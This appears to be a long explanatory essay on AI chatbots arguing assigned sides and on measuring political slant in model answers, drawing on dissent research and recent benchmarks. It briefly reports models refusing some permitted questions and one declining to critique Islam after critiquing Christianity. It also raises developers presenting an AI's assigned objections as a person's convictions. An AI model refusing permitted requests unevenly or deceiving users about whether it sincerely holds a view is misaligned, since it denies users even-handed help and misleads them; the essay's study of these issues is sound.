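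Of the students who talked with the opposing bot, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced bot and 33% for the agreeable one. The paper's introduction places this change in the later discussion with a person, but the researchers compared positions before and after the chatbot, so the result does not show that students were readier to change their minds when talking to people. A change from "agree" to "not sure" also counted. Many students cannot have held firm views to begin with, since a third changed position even after a bot that only agreed with them. With groups this small, the difference between the opposing and agreeable bots was not statistically significant.

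In the discussion that followed, students talked with a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus. Students expressed agreement in 31% of exchanges after talking with the opposing bot and in 49% after talking with the agreeable one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in every group. Song and colleagues treated each exchange as separate evidence, although the same students produced several of them, which makes the difference in agreement look more certain than it is.

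The difference, if real, is not obviously bad. Students who had practised against opposition were slower to say "I agree", which is a sensible response to a partner reading out prepared arguments. When they praised that partner, they mostly mentioned the quality of the reasoning, while students who had used the agreeable bot more often mentioned friendliness.

Students also trusted the opposing bot less, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for the balanced bot and 5.17 for the agreeable one, perhaps partly because it had no position of its own. Its instructions were to oppose whatever the student said, so if a student adopted its view, it argued for the one the student had just given up.

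## Does it matter that the AI does not hold the view it defends?

A hospice doctor who opposes assisted dying would be glad to have convinced someone, but a chatbot playing her has no stake in the law and would argue for assisted dying just as readily if asked.

Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from those who believe them. The case for insisting on this has four premises:

1. People who hold a view put their best effort into defending it.
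2. The fact that they hold it is evidence that a reasonable person can accept it.
3. Their presence makes the listener answerable to someone.
4. Someone who is only playing a role supplies none of these things.

If all four are true, the woman loses a good deal by arguing with a simulated doctor, even one that argues competently.

### Effort

People tend to argue less well for views they don't hold. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a study of designers who faced an AI antagonist, human devil's advocates can struggle to make points they don't believe, and their colleagues may dislike or isolate them for constantly opposing the group.

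Some lie-detection research relies on the difficulty of arguing for a view you don't hold. *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, by Leal, Vrij and colleagues, builds on an interview method in which people give reasons for an opinion they claim to hold, then play devil's advocate against it. The idea is that honest people have more to say for their opinion than against it, while liars are already defending something they don't believe.

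The idea that advocates defend a view better when they hold it is more convincing as a claim about knowledge than about effort. A chatbot does not get tired and has no colleagues to offend, so it has less reason than a person to hold back. Some models won fewer debates when they defended the side they had not chosen, but the judge's own opinion could explain that. A doctor who opposes a law, however, has probably spent years noticing cases that support her view, and most of them have never appeared in print. A chatbot could draw on every published argument and still not know about those cases.

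### Belief as evidence

An informed person's disagreement can be a reason for doubt even before they explain it. Stein (2018), writing in a law review, argues that a peer's disagreement is evidence that nobody can rationally ignore, and that it should lower one's confidence. Philosophers dispute how much weight it deserves, but the basic point is easy to express with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(she objects if the worry is sound) / P(she objects if the worry is unfounded)

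Suppose the woman thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that legalisation would put serious pressure on patients. She also thinks a hospice doctor would have a 60% chance of opposing the law if the pressure were serious and a 30% chance if it were not. Learning that a real doctor opposes it should then double her odds to 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. The simulated doctor is certain to object in either case because she told it to, so its objection alone should leave her odds at 1 to 4. Its arguments may still give her reason to change her mind.

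However, she doesn't need to talk to someone who holds the view to get this evidence. A survey of hospice doctors would be better than one doctor's opinion, since in a large country at least one doctor will oppose almost any law, and a chatbot can report what the survey found. The risk is that she will give the character's conviction weight it doesn't have. "After twenty years on the ward, I'm certain of this" is a reason to think again only if a real doctor says it.

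### Being answerable

A glib reply from the woman could hurt a real doctor, and a good one could change the doctor's mind. The doctor can also ask her next week whether she has thought any more about it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says you can't argue with someone who is pretending. The woman has little reason to answer the simulated doctor carefully if nothing depends on her answer, and she can close the chat whenever she likes.

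But many people avoid political opponents altogether, and those who do have to answer to one may defend their reputation instead of reconsidering. The woman can concede a point to a chatbot without losing face. A chatbot can also refuse to accept a weak reply, as long as it doesn't gradually start agreeing with her. Nobody in that conversation is owed an answer, though, which matters more if she wants to live on good terms with people who disagree with her than if she only wants to know whether she is right.

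A chatbot playing a role can supply some of what a sincere opponent does, since it can argue thoroughly and report who believes what. But it cannot be a person the user owes an answer to. If that is the main loss, sincerity should make a difference even when the arguments are identical.

### The same words, sincere or assigned

Nemeth tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They sat at one table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

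The researchers had written all the messages that each participant saw from the other three supposed colleagues. Two of them agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than those who had faced the sincere dissenter. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right. This comparison does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than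 no opposition, because both groups faced opposition.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. Some participants believed she was dissenting sincerely. Others knew she was playing devil's advocate. The researchers varied what this second group knew about her real opinion: nothing, that she agreed with the majority, or that she believed the view she was arguing.

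Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when participants knew she believed what she was arguing.

That last result poses a problem for the sincerity argument. The script was the same in every condition, so the sincere dissenter cannot have succeeded by trying harder. Her belief's value as evidence doesn't explain her success either, since some participants knew that the devil's advocate held the same belief. The most likely explanation is that people treat someone differently when she is carrying out an assignment. Nemeth suggests that they see no courage in assigned dissent and know they cannot persuade a person who is playing a part.

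The "authentic" dissenter was also staged. She was a set of prepared messages in the first experiment and an accomplice with a script in the second. Participants were responding to what they believed about her, so a chatbot could, in principle, have the same effect on people who mistook it for a sincere opponent.

Later experiments used people who really disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent confirmation bias in the groups' search for information. Confidence partly explained this, which suggests that people look harder for contrary information when a colleague's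 disagreement makes them less sure. But these dissenters chose their own words, so they may have had better arguments.

A devil's advocate seems to be a poor substitute for a real dissenter, but often an improvement on unopposed advice. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action when they had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier research, groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on expert advice without built-in conflict.

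### AI devil's advocates in groups

An AI devil's advocate at least spares a person the unpopular job. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested one with 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI model, which the researchers deliberately trained on biased data, gave the groups a recommendation for each defendant.

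Most groups also had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, and they knew what it was. It argued against either the majority's first opinion or the AI recommendation. In some groups it only raised three criticisms at the start, while in others it kept replying to what people wrote.

Groups became clearly more accurate only when the devil's advocate argued against the AI recommendation and kept replying. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, with a margin of error that put it anywhere from almost nothing to twice that size. The gain came mainly from cases like those in the recommending model's training data. The model was least accurate on Black defendants with few previous offences, whom the researchers had left out of that data. Arguing against the majority, which is a devil's advocate's usual job, had no significant effect on accuracy.

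Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. People may not enjoy the opposition that helps them, so a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI opponent is helping.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which dissent was risky. The 96 Korean participants worked online in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus.

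Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o raised its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Everyone knew an AI was taking part, but only the junior knew about the private channel.

Neither version did much to change decisions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report that the outcome matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. The seniors' own ratings of the discussion also stayed much the same, while the juniors' ratings changed a good deal:

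| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI raised its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere. One participant said that they made the discussion more fluid and prompted a second look at the seniors' point of view. Relaying the juniors' objections backfired. These juniors typed somewhat more, although that could be chance, and the seniors often dismissed what the AI posted. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored an objection the AI had come up with, but knew that their own opinion was being ignored when the AI had relayed it.

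Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the figures are imprecise. The private channel also gave juniors more to do and made them wait for the AI's next turn, which may explain some of their dissatisfaction. But several participants said they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, and they understandably found it less credible as a result.

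### From a group to one person

A dissenter in a group breaks the majority's unanimity, and Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that even a mistaken challenger frees other people to disagree. An AI may do a little of this for a junior who is afraid to speak. The woman thinking alone is in a different position because she isn't hiding any doubts. She agrees with her friends and wants to find out whether they have all missed something.

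She also chose to have an opponent, while Nemeth's participants had no choice. Someone who looks for objections may resist them less. But she may also feel that asking was enough, and become more certain than before.

Most importantly, the woman may have no opponent at all if she doesn't use an AI. Experiments on individuals are then more relevant than the comparison between sincere and assigned dissent, and they show that an argument can work even when the one making it doesn't believe it. People who knew they were arguing with a chatbot still lost some of their confidence in conspiracy theories, and people who considered the opposite by themselves weighed evidence more fairly.

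Unlike Nemeth's research, those experiments did not measure whether people had thoughts of their own and considered both sides. So it is unclear whether a simulated doctor would broaden the woman's thinking or mostly help her rehearse her defences. She could use Nemeth's method and list her thoughts about the law after the conversation. If nearly all are rebuttals, the exercise probably did little to test her view.

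### Performance and deception

Arguing for a view one does not hold isn't a lie if everyone involved knows that this is happening. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both speakers know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. Claude's honesty standards cover only sincere assertions, so it may write counterarguments, a persuasive essay or a character's lines on request without being dishonest. It may add that the content doesn't reflect its own view, but it doesn't have to.

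This depends on what both speakers know, and users do not always know that the AI may not hold the view it defends. If a company designs an app to disagree with its users without telling them, they may mistake its objections for an honest verdict. If the woman forwards the simulated doctor's speech to a friend, the friend may think a real doctor wrote it.

The constitution defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The woman who asks for the case against assisted dying consents to a one-sided answer, but not to an invented statistic. The constitution also lets companies that build on Claude give it another name and personality, but they may not have it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks whether it is.

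Users need to know that they are talking with an AI, that it is arguing an assigned side, and whether the character it plays is invented or based on a real person. If the user set up the exercise, a sentence at the start should be enough. If a developer designed the AI to disagree, the notice should stay on the screen, because the user may not have agreed to a role-play. Factual claims need more care, since a user may remember a false figure long after forgetting that a character supplied it.

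An AI that admits it doesn't hold the view it defends has the same disadvantage as a devil's advocate. Nemeth's dissenter improved people's thinking only when they wrongly believed that nobody had assigned her the role. A developer could try to recover that benefit by presenting the AI's objections as a person's convictions, but that would be deception.

A chatbot can still disagree sincerely in the constitution's sense. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, and to disagree even with experts when it has good reason. Suppose the woman says that no country has widened its assisted dying law after passing it. The chatbot can stop playing the doctor and tell her that this is false, because Belgium and Canada have done so. People dispute whether a language model believes anything, but the chatbot would at least say this without a role to play. On the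 moral question, the constitution asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, so the chatbot will usually be playing a role when it opposes her.

### Passing on real people's words

A chatbot could pass on what real opponents have said instead of playing an opponent itself. The blog post *conviction by proxy* defends a similar practice in meetings, where a facilitator raises a doubt that someone has submitted anonymously. The person who submitted the doubt meant it, so it is "only faceless", whereas an objection assigned by the facilitator might be one that nobody in the room holds. The post assumes that people dig in against a devil's advocate because they sense insincerity.

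Nemeth's second experiment casts some doubt on that assumption, because the devil's advocate did not help even when people knew that she believed her case. The relay that Lee and colleagues tested was not a fair test of the idea, though its results look worse for it. The seniors had no way of knowing that any of the AI's messages conveyed a person's view, so they could not respond to that person's sincerity. Lee and Lee conclude that anonymity and authenticity differ. A system can protect a dissenter by withholding their name without hiding that they exist.

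The woman's chatbot doesn't need to hide anything. She could ask it to find published statements by hospice doctors who oppose the law, give the name, date and source of each, and present their objections in the doctors' own words. She would get arguments and examples chosen by people who hold the view, possibly including a case no model would have come up with. She would also have evidence that informed people hold it.

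She would still not be answerable to anyone, because the doctors can't hear her replies. If the chatbot answers on a doctor's behalf, it is playing a role again and should make clear where the quotation ends. But she would now have the names of real opponents and could write to one of them. That doctor might write back, ask her a question, or even change their own mind.

The woman would need to check the quotations against their sources, since a model can invent them or cut out an important qualification. The model would also choose which doctors she hears from. If it picked only those whose objections are easy to answer, she would get a misleading picture of the opposition even if every quotation were genuine.

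## How can an answer give both sides and still lean?

A chatbot can also favour one side when it answers in its own words. If the woman asks whether assisted dying should be legal, she will probably get arguments on both sides. Even if they are all accurate, the answer can make one side look stronger.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) uses the term argument salience for how much emphasis an answer gives each argument. One lopsided answer may be an accident, but a model whose answers keep favouring the same side has a slant.

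### How emphasis favours a side

When someone asks whether to abolish the death penalty, the model has to decide which arguments to include, and it could easily give three for abolition and one against. If the user wants a short answer, the model also has to decide which arguments to drop. People who want a quick summary won't see an argument that appears in 500-word answers but never in 50-word ones.

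Even with the same number of arguments on each side, the model can spend four sentences on one and half a sentence on another. It can open with one side, so that the other reads like a reply. It can also raise an argument only to dismiss it. Compare these two sentences:

> Some families want to see the killer executed, but many find that decades of appeals only prolong their grief.

> Many families find that decades of appeals only prolong their grief, but some want to see the killer executed.

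Both report the same facts, but each ends with a different group of families. A model that always put the supporters' point before the "but" could mention every reason they have and still leave the impression that none of those reasons is sound.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques of this kind, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, or using "noted" for one side's statements and "claimed" for the other's. Each choice is defensible in a single answer, because every answer has to start somewhere and leave something out. A lean shows up only when someone compares many answers.

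### A 200-word answer, measured

To measure space, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count the words an answer devotes to each argument. They call this number the argument's substance size, S(a). Some words express several arguments at once, and the researchers divide those equally:

S(a) = words that express only argument a + a's share of words that express several arguments

Dividing by the length of the whole answer, W, gives the share of the answer that the argument receives:

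λ(a) = S(a) / W

For example, an invented 200-word answer about the death penalty gives two arguments on each side. The two arguments for abolition share a 12-word clause, so each gets six of its words.

| Argument | Own words | Shared words | S(a) | λ(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish: courts can execute an innocent person | 42 | 6 | 48 | 24% |
| Abolish: executions do not deter murder | 26 | 6 | 32 | 16% |
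| Keep: death is the proportionate penalty for the worst murders | 25 | 0 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Keep: an execution gives the victim's family justice | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5% |

This answer gives 80 words to the case for abolishing the death penalty and 40 to the case for keeping it. Someone who only counted arguments would call it balanced, because it has two on each side. The other 80 words are the introduction, the conclusion, connecting words and hedges such as "some argue", which don't count towards either case.

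A simple way to put the lean into one number is to divide the difference by the total:

(80 − 40) / (80 + 40) = 0.33

The lean is 0 when both sides get equal space and 1 when one side gets all of it. Suppose the answer mentions the victim's family only to say that executions rarely bring them peace. If we count only the arguments the answer asserts, the sides have 80 and 25 words, and the lean rises to 55/105, or 0.52. Dismissing the argument about the family therefore adds 0.19 to the lean, an increase that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call assertion asymmetry.

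### What eight models emphasised

The researchers checked answers against ArgKP, a collection of 243 short arguments on 28 topics. A professional debater wrote the arguments to summarise what ordinary people had said. One topic is whether assisted suicide should be a crime. ArgKP lists six arguments that it should, including that it violates the doctor's role and that ill people may lack clear judgement, and four that it should not, including that it reduces suffering.

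Eight models answered a neutral question on each topic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Each model answered every question five times at each of six lengths, from a maximum of 50 words to no limit. Two models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each response asserted, dismissed or left out each listed argument, and labelled the words.

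Even with up to 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. The share of arguments a model never asserted in answers of up to 200 words ranged from 25.5% to 34.6%. Only 13.4% to 22.2% of the arguments were what the researchers call core arguments, meaning that the model asserted them in at least three of its five answers at each of the four shortest lengths.

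To see which side these choices favoured, the researchers placed topics on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, an economic scale from left to right, or both. Two models proposed labels, and the researchers kept and checked the ones both models agreed on. This gave 19 social topics and 9 economic ones. The labels are crude. For example, a hospice doctor who wants assisted suicide to remain a crime would presumably count as authoritarian, though few such doctors would describe themselves that way.

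A model's tilt is positive if it favours libertarian or left-wing arguments. ArgKP has slightly more of these, so a model that treated every argument alike would still have a tilt of 0.040 on the social scale and 0.063 on the economic one. These are the baselines for the first three measures below:

| Average across the eight models (range in brackets) | Social | Economic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: which arguments the model asserts | Above the baseline for all eight | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.24) |
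| Priority: which arguments survive in short answers | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| Elaboration: how much space arguments get | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.32) | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.44) |
| Answers that open with a libertarian or left-wing argument | 62.5% (55% to 68%) | 57.3% (52% to 61%) |
| Assertion asymmetry | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The average economic tilt for space, 0.31, is about the same as in the invented answer, which gave one side twice as many words as the other. GPT-4o had the largest tilt, at 0.44. Grok 4 was the closest to even-handed on economics. Its coverage was slightly below the baseline, and its other two economic tilts were so close to the baseline that the difference could be due to variation between its answers. On social topics, it leaned about as much as the other models.

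Putting the other side's argument first did not always help that side. On social topics, the model dismissed the opening argument in 9.6% of answers that began with an authoritarian argument and 2.0% of those that began with a libertarian one.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with each of two human checkers on about 93% of 200 decisions about whether an answer asserted, dismissed or omitted an argument. Agreement fell to about 80% for arguments it had judged dismissed, but the two people agreed with each other no more often than that. The economic results rest on only nine topics, and every question was in English. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have successors, but the newer models in the study leaned the same way.

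The fixed list is a more serious limitation. Its arguments about assisted suicide leave out the worry that the law will gradually widen to cover new groups of patients. If a model spent 60 words on that worry, none of them would count toward the opponents' side.

The measure also doesn't account for whether an argument is any good. ArgKP lists both the claim that the death penalty saves the state money and the claim that it wastes resources. The first is usually false in the United States, so an accurate answer would assert only the second, and that would count as a lean towards abolition. Some of the models' lean could therefore come from accuracy. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say that their figures don't show whether the favoured arguments are right.

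### Who feels represented?

Researchers can ask people whether an answer includes their view, instead of checking the answer against a list. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant wrote their view on three questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view.

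The researchers grouped participants who had voted alike, and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group gives it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representation. The Overton score, which measures how much of the range of reasonable views an answer includes, is then

viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

There were six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that satisfied only the 61% of people who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score 0.66 on a second version of the measure, which weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

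The models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, scored 0.39 on average. Taking the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would raise this to 0.69, so asking several models helps, but many people would still feel left out. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, a little less than the 0.52 an answer would get by satisfying only the largest group each time. Even people with the most common view often didn't feel represented, perhaps partly because people who share a view disagree about whether an answer expresses it.

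*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a system can look more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports. The risk is real, because when Kim and colleagues asked models for more varied essays, many of the arguments matched nothing the human writers had said.

The user can also narrow an answer by accident. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user's belief was known. So the woman would do better to ask for the range of views before mentioning that she supports assisted dying.

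### What readers on each side think

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked which way the answers leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning (Stanford Graduate School of Business).

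Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing lean in the models' answers. Partisans tend to see even fair coverage as biased against them, which could explain the Republicans' view but not the Democrats'. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. Equal approval alone is not enough, because both sides might equally dislike an answer that looks neutral, such as a refusal to discuss the issue. The answer must also be on what economists call the Pareto frontier, which means that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

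The researchers chose 20 disputed American policies and took 200 questions about them from Reddit, some calmly worded and some angry. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each saw four issues. For each issue, they said where they stood and rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

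The balanced answers averaged 0.68 from people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from those on the liberal side. GPT-5.4's usual answers got 0.60 and 0.72, so liberals liked them slightly more than the balanced answers and conservatives liked them a good deal less. The usual answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, by 0.06 to 0.10. Grok's scored almost the same with both, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides liked them less than the balanced answers. The balanced answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%.

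When people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their own side, their approval fell by less than 10% on average, and their agreement that the answer was fair hardly changed. On abortion, though, approval was 26% lower among conservatives. Assisted dying raises some of the same questions about ending a life, so people with firm views on it might also dislike a balanced answer.

### OpenAI's own test

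OpenAI tests for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias). It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason.

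In October 2025, the worst-case bias scores for the older o3 and GPT-4o models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Uneven coverage was among the three most common faults. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score zero, so it is unclear what a small score means.

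OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and everything else people ask about. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on a grader that reads one response at a time, and a small lean in emphasis may be visible only across many.

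AI graders can also take sides. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models did this when judging answers to questions without a consensus, even though their own answers to such questions were balanced. This is a bigger problem for a test that asks the judge how biased an answer is than for Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test, where the judge only had to decide whether an argument was present.

### One answer, different verdicts

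These tests can disagree about the same answer because each has its own idea of what an unslanted answer looks like:

| Test | An answer has no slant if |
|---|---|
| Argument salience | it emphasises every listed argument equally |
| Overton pluralism | people with every viewpoint feel represented |
| Perceived slant | readers think that it favours neither party |
| Balanced approval | both sides like it equally, and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less |
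| OpenAI's evaluation | a grader finds none of five listed faults |
| Paired requests | the model would treat the mirror-image request the same way |

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the death penalty with two 90-word paragraphs, one arguing that the state should never kill and the other that the worst murderers deserve to die. Readers on both sides might well approve. But people who accept the death penalty in principle and don't trust the courts with it, or who would execute only terrorists, would find their views missing. The answer could therefore pass the test of balanced approval and still get a low Overton score.

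Now suppose the chatbot lists seven viewpoints, including those two, and five of them oppose executions. More people would feel represented, but a supporter of the death penalty would see an answer mostly against it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a hint of this conflict. Readers in Westwood's study tended to see models with higher Overton scores as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between Overton score and perceived neutrality. The comparison covered only seven models and 15 questions, so this could easily be chance.

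If the woman wants to check whether she has missed an argument, the seven viewpoints are more useful, even if most of them lean one way. If she wants an answer to share with people on both sides before the vote, the two paragraphs are probably better.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can try to train a model not to lean. Phan and colleagues treat bias as inconsistency. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but when asked for one of Islam, it declined to attack the religion and offered to criticise particular laws and movements instead. Either response might be reasonable alone, but together they suggest a double standard.

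Their method, Political Consistency Training, works like this:

1. For each topic, a model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning example answer.
2. The model in training writes its own answer.
3. A judge model places that answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and also scores how helpful it is.
4. The training multiplies a reward for balance, which is highest at 3, by a reward for helpfulness.

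Multiplying the rewards for helpfulness and neutrality stops the model from getting a high reward by being balanced but useless. If the helpfulness reward is zero, the total is zero however neutral the wording. For a second set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness, so the model learns to carry out requests from either side.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. They tested it with 1,000 pairs of requests about matched subjects, such as arguing that socialism is bad and that capitalism is bad. GPT-5.5 scored how evenly the model framed the two subjects and how helpful it was. The framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for framing and 87.6% for helpfulness.

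That comparison favors the trained model, because the judges in training and testing used the same list of 38 techniques. Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, which the researchers did not use for training, is better evidence. The model's score on it rose from 82% to 98%, higher than the score of any larger model they tried.

Instructions worked less well than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Asking a model to be neutral may work partly by making it say less, which would also help explain why readers in Westwood's study found such answers less slanted.

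The method has not been tested on the problem Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured. Each test request is for one side only, so it is unknown whether the trained model would divide a two-sided answer more evenly. The midpoint also depends on the example answers. If the right-leaning example were a caricature and the left-leaning one were moderate, the model would learn to treat a point between them as neutral.

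Some of the matched pairs are questionable too. One is veganism and the carnivore diet (eating only animal products), and the test includes requests for evidence that each is good. Researchers have studied plant-based diets far more thoroughly, so an honest model should have more evidence to offer for veganism. A judge looking for equal treatment might penalise it for that.

### When equal emphasis misleads

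Giving a weak claim the same weight as a strong one is called false balance. If an answer gave 40 words to the claim that executions save money and 40 to the claim that they cost more, a reader would think the question was open. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of biased techniques, and say their training should affect only contested matters, not consensus positions. But a model that rewards the midpoint has to distinguish between the two.

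Public opinion cannot settle that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition lets in popular mistakes, such as the neighbour's belief about the cost of prison. An Overton answer might have to include that belief, although it could also include a correction.

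Stray and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect that balanced approval would favour accuracy even on factual questions, because readers would object to misleading arguments from the other side. They have not tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt it, because people in them mostly could not tell when their conversation partner had said something false.

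People also complain of false balance when the dispute is not about evidence. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". But whether public money should pay for private schooling is partly a question of values, and many people disagree with that participant. A model that left out a side whenever someone was certain it was wrong could rarely present both sides of a disputed question.

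A model should weigh factual claims by the evidence and give moral positions a fair hearing even if it has no evidence to rank them by. This can be hard to apply because most arguments contain both. "Executions deter murder, so we should keep them" combines a factual claim that research has not settled with a moral assumption that deterring murder would justify killing a prisoner. An answer can report the research without giving each side equal space, then present the moral disagreement more evenly.

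Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) think the search for a neutral point is a mistake. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, they argue that nobody has defined political neutrality well, so "bias", meaning a departure from it, isn't well defined either. They prefer to describe the positions models take. They had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions as a legislator, judge or voter, and compared their votes with real people's. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others.

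A single overall score can hide a model's tilt on particular issues. A model could favour one side on guns and the other on immigration, have an average tilt of zero, and mislead users about both. Stray and colleagues found that most models' usual answers pleased liberal readers more overall, but pleased conservative readers more on school vouchers and hate speech.

A left–right scale can also miss a lean. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models generally left religion out when they answered everyday ethical questions. The researchers asked 1,125 people how relevant religion was to such questions and kept the 150 questions on which people and models disagreed most, so the problem is probably smaller in ordinary use. But many opponents of assisted dying object mainly on religious grounds. An answer that replaced religion with a second argument about safeguards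 could give both sides equal space and still misrepresent those opponents.

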